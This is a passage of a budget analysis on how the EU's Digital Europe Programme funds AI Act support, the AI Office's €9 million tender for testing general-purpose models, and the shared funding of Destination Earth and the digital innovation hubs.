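### Support for the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. In the 2023–24 programme, the European Commission planned four actions to support it:

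- preparation of an "AI Innovation Accelerator" to help companies comply;
- coordination of the national regulatory sandboxes;
- a database of high-risk AI systems;
- a pilot for future EU testing facilities.

The summary tables have no separate total for these four actions. Three of them shared €67.5 million of grants with four other topics, including the foundation model. *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*, a DevelopmentAid funding listing, gives the pilot's budget as €1.5 million. Grants for AI Act support therefore came to more than €1.5 million but well below €67.5 million. The database, the fourth action, was an extra cost. A precise figure would require adding up the budgets of all four actions.

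In December 2023, the Commission planned to spend one fifth of the 2024 work programme's funding on strengthening AI, including large language models and the AI Act, according to Kurzy.cz's *Over €760 million investment from the Digital Europe Programme*. This figure is too broad to show where the money goes.

In the current programme, the Commission lists enforcement of the AI Act among its aims, but the AI chapter has no separate action for it. Enforcement has still created new costs. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models (those that can perform many different tasks), needs outside experts to test them.

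The tender notice for this work is the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which has the same title as the law. Five of its six lots each cover one risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and wider risks to society. Contractors would model how each harm could happen, build private tests for the Commission and brief it on new developments. The sixth lot pays for software that tests models acting as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

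The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the value at €9.08 million when the Commission first announced the tender. By July 2025 the value was €9.33 million, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a copy of the notice on the Romanian tender website licitatia.ro.

It is less clear which budget line funds the contracts. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) names DIGITAL as the funder but does not identify a budget line, and the description of the tender in the notice does not mention funding. The AI objective is the most likely source. Its budget line has about €114 million for purchases in 2025–27, roughly €18 million more than the purchases planned for data, cloud and the Apply AI strategy. The €9 million would fit into that gap, but so would other costs, such as running the programme. Without a document that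 names line 02 04 03, the contracts should not count as spending under the AI objective.

### Lines that several objectives share

Destination Earth and the innovation hubs make up more than half of the AI chapter, so counting them in full would greatly overstate what the AI objective spends.

The European Space Agency, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the satellite organisation EUMETSAT carry out Destination Earth under indirect management. It is the only indirectly managed project on the AI line, where the European Commission plans €73.6 million for indirect management in 2027. The AI objective therefore pays about €74 million of the €120 million, and the supercomputing objective pays the other €46 million or so.

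The AI budget line's share of Destination Earth funding changes over time. In the 2023–24 programme, as of December 2023, the line provided €68 million of the €90 million, about three quarters. The European Commission later raised that programme's Destination Earth budget to €111.3 million, so the earlier split doesn't cover the full amount.

The Commission includes the hubs in the AI chapter because most of them help organisations to adopt AI. However, part of their €272.2 million comes from the objectives for digital skills and for the deployment of digital technology. The Commission does not publish the split in the work programme, but the grant budgets can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on the AI line's share. The AI line has €356.4 million for grants in 2025–27. If all the grants for data, cloud and the Apply AI strategy come from this line, about €172 million is left for the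 hubs. The hubs are due to receive €268 million in grants, so at least €96 million would have to come from elsewhere.

The AI objective's share may be smaller still, because the objective also helps pay for work outside the AI chapter. The Commission lists it as a funding source for digital infrastructure that several countries build together, and for a group of projects on justice systems, online safety and disinformation. A total of the AI chapter alone therefore includes money from other objectives and misses some of the AI objective's own spending.
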